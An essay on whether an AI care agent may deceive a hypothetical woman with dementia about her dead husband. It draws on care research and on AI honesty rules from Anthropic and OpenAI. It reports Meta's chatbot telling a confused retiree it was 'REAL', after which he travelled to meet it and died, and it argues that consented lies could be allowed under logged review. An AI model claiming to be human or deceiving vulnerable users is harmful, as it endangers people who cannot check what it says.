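In *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they thought a "good lie" or "white lie" could be acceptable. Taken literally, these views contradict each other, because a white lie is also meant to deceive. The participants may have been objecting to lies that serve the liar. Those with memory problems were well enough to join a discussion, so they were partly guessing what they would want later.

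### Does it help?

There is very little good evidence that any of these responses works better than another. In validation therapy, the carer accepts the person's version of reality and responds to the feeling behind it. Neal and Barton Wright's 2003 Cochrane review found only three trials of it, with 116 people in total, too few to decide whether it works. In simulated presence, staff play a recording of a relative's voice. A 2017 Cochrane review by Iosief Abraha and colleagues also found three trials, with 144 people, and rated the evidence as very low quality.

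Distraction is usually one part of a wider training programme for staff, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Lying is even harder to study, because few ethics committees would let researchers assign people with dementia to be lied to for a year. Carers know from experience that a lie can calm someone for an evening, but it is unknown whether the person is better off for it after six months.

An agent could improve on this for Ruth by recording how she was half an hour after each kind of answer and showing her daughter which ones helped. The panel recommended that carers keep this sort of record, but few have the time.

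### For and against

Lying can seem kinder. If Ruth asks about her husband four evenings a week and is always told the whole truth, she will learn of his death more than 200 times a year. She can't use the information, because she forgets it by morning.

*Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, a Japanese study of care managers, gives reasons for telling someone that their spouse has died. People have a right to know, telling them respects their autonomy, and they can go to the funeral and adjust to the loss. The last two reasons apply mainly to a recent death. Ruth went to her husband's funeral long ago. If her brother died this week, she should have the chance to go to his funeral, even if she would forget it.

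*The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* reports that opponents see untruths as a betrayal of trust or even a form of abuse. Losing trust also has practical consequences. Ruth's memory comes and goes, and on a clear morning she may remember both that her husband is dead and that the agent said he would be home at seven. She would then have less reason to believe the agent about her tablets, or about a man on the phone who wants her savings. The inquiry panel warned that people with paranoid beliefs often look for evidence that others are lying to them, so a discovered lie could do the most damage to people who are already suspicious.

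Lying also extends beyond grief. *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, found that most had told therapeutic lies. They did so to reassure agitated patients, but also to get patients to eat, take medicine or join in therapy, and to stop them leaving the building. In *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing homes, staff mixed medicine into yogurt without telling residents, and told a woman asking for her dead husband that he was at the cottage with their son. Some staff felt forced to lie because the family had hidden the truth first.

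Lying to a person with dementia appeals to carers partly because it is quick. A carer with six people to wash before breakfast doesn't have twenty minutes to look through photographs with one of them. An AI agent does, and it can answer the same question for the ninth time without sounding irritated, so one of the main excuses for lying doesn't apply to it. But if an agent habitually soothes residents with falsehoods, the habit is harder to notice than it would be in one careless nurse.

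### What the AI companies allow

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith set a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Many people think it fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind".

Under these rules the agent may tell Ruth the truth, ask about her husband, or suggest a walk to the tulips. It may also leave her belief uncorrected, because its duty to volunteer information is weak and kindness can outweigh it. It may not say "He'll be home at seven". It may not give the going-along answer either, even though it really is half past five, because the rules also forbid technically true statements that create a false impression.

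If Ruth asks directly whether he is coming home tonight, the agent can truthfully say, "No, not tonight. Are you worried about something?" A strict reader could object that this suggests he might come tomorrow. But that suggestion is only a side effect if the agent isn't trying to plant the idea. Ruth already believed that he comes home from work.

Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, such as lines in a role-play, which both speakers know are not the model's own view. The model isn't breaking the rules when it plays a part or lies to a user at that user's request. But it must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A user can set up a game in which the model claims to be human, but a business that builds a product on the model can't remove this rule. So a care home can't have the agent pose as a nurse when a resident sincerely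 asks who is speaking.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Ruth's records show that her husband is dead, so an agent with access to them would not meet that standard by saying either "He'll be home at seven" or "I'm not sure".

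The previous edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) made the rule against lying a default that users could explicitly lift for themselves, and it didn't treat role-play as lying. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition similar to the old one, philosophically and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and Ruth's question is one of those.

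### The man who went to meet a chatbot

The rule about claiming to be human matters most for people who can't easily check. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes what happened to Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

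On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. It flirted with him and suggested meeting. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused, and repeatedly asked whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL" and gave him a New York address and a door code. On 25 March 2025 his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. Police officers said they couldn't stop him. He set off for the station in the dark, fell near a car park, and died three days later. His family found the messages only after the fall.

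The chat opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the bot's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Meta's internal rules did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people. Meta declined to comment on the death, and four months after it happened, its personas were still telling a reporter they were real.

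New York now requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The rule would probably not have helped much here, since the whole conversation was about a thousand words long and already began with a notice. A truthful answer to his question might have helped. His daughter thought it would probably have stopped him from believing that someone was waiting for him, though nobody can be sure.

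This lie wasn't therapeutic deception, because nobody told it to spare him distress. But it does show that someone with a failing memory may act on what software tells them. If the agent tells Ruth that her husband's train gets in at seven, she may go out to meet it.

### Robot pets and the voices of the dead

Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it, is the best-studied companion robot for dementia. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some got the working seal, some got the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest had usual care. The working seal improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping people engaged. Much of the comfort may therefore come from holding something soft, which doesn't depend on thinking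 it is alive.

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot's appearance is itself a deception. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) contrasts Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argue that intending to deceive is wrong even when well meant, with writers who judge deception by its results. Tamir would limit designers to the minimum deception that care requires. For a robot cat, that minimum seems close to zero. Carers can put it on the table without telling Ruth it is a cat, and see whether she reaches for it. If she calls it by the name of a pet she once had, nobody needs to correct her. If she worries that it isn't eating, someone should tell her it's a toy or take it away for a while.

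The inquiry panel would rather bring in real animals and children. That is better where a home can manage it, but a real cat can't be relied on to comfort someone at three in the morning.

Cloned voices are more troubling. In 2022 Amazon demonstrated an Alexa feature that read a child a story in the voice of a dead grandmother. Simulated presence uses recordings of things a relative actually said, but a clone can say anything, including a new answer every night to "When will you be home?" Ruth would think she was talking to her husband, and would probably swallow a tablet she had just refused if that voice asked her to. No study of ordinary recordings shows that cloned voices are safe. If her husband left a birthday message on an old answering machine, the agent could play it to her and tell her it is a recording.

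### Can Ruth give permission in advance?

The agent can ask Ruth about this while she is well and record her answer with her other wishes. Suppose that at 68 she said, "If I've forgotten he's dead, let me think he's at work. Don't make me lose him every night."

People can agree to be misled, as patients in drug trials do when they accept that they may be taking a dummy pill. Ruth's request removes much of what is wrong with the lie, since telling it no longer betrays her. Her consent also takes the lie outside Askell and Carlsmith's definition of deception, which covers false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood. But the lie still isn't performative, because only one of the two speakers now knows it is an act. Askell and Carlsmith's example of a user setting up a game concerns later instructions in the same conversation, whereas Ruth made her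 request eight years ago, before most of her illness.

Her permission to be lied to also has a problem that her other instructions don't. She can cancel the vegetarian sausages by asking for pork, but she can't cancel a lie unless she finds out about it.

On most evenings Ruth's earlier and present wishes don't conflict. Dworkin could accept the lie because it respects her earlier decision, and Dresser could accept it because it comforts her now. The wishes may conflict on an evening when Ruth says, "Tell me honestly. Is he dead?" The agent should then tell her the truth gently, stay with her, and ask her daughter or a carer to ring. Boni-Saenz's rule for sex, that the earlier and the later person must both agree, also works well here. The agent may tell the lie only if Ruth allowed it earlier and isn't asking for the truth now.

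The permission should also state which subject it covers. If Ruth lets the agent say that her husband is at work, it still shouldn't tell her that her tablets are sweets, that the front door is broken, or that her daughter is coming this afternoon. The people best placed to stretch the permission all gain from doing so. Her daughter gets quieter evenings, a care home needs fewer staff, and the company gets fewer complaints. Margaret, the friend Ruth chose as reviewer, should therefore see a log of every untruth, with what Ruth asked, what the agent answered and what Ruth did next. If the log shows that Ruth laid a place for her husband and was crying by nine, Margaret should be able to withdraw the permission.

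If Ruth never gave permission, the agent should keep to true answers. Her daughter can still tell the lie herself, ideally after the family and carers have agreed that it is in Ruth's best interests and decided what everyone will say. The agent doesn't have to contradict her, but it shouldn't add details of its own. This will sometimes leave Ruth in tears when a lie would have calmed her, and a relative may reasonably think the rule is cruel.

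Ruth can regain some control during clear spells. If she says one morning, "You told me he was at work," the agent should admit it, play her the recording of what she asked for at 68, and ask whether she wants the deception to continue.
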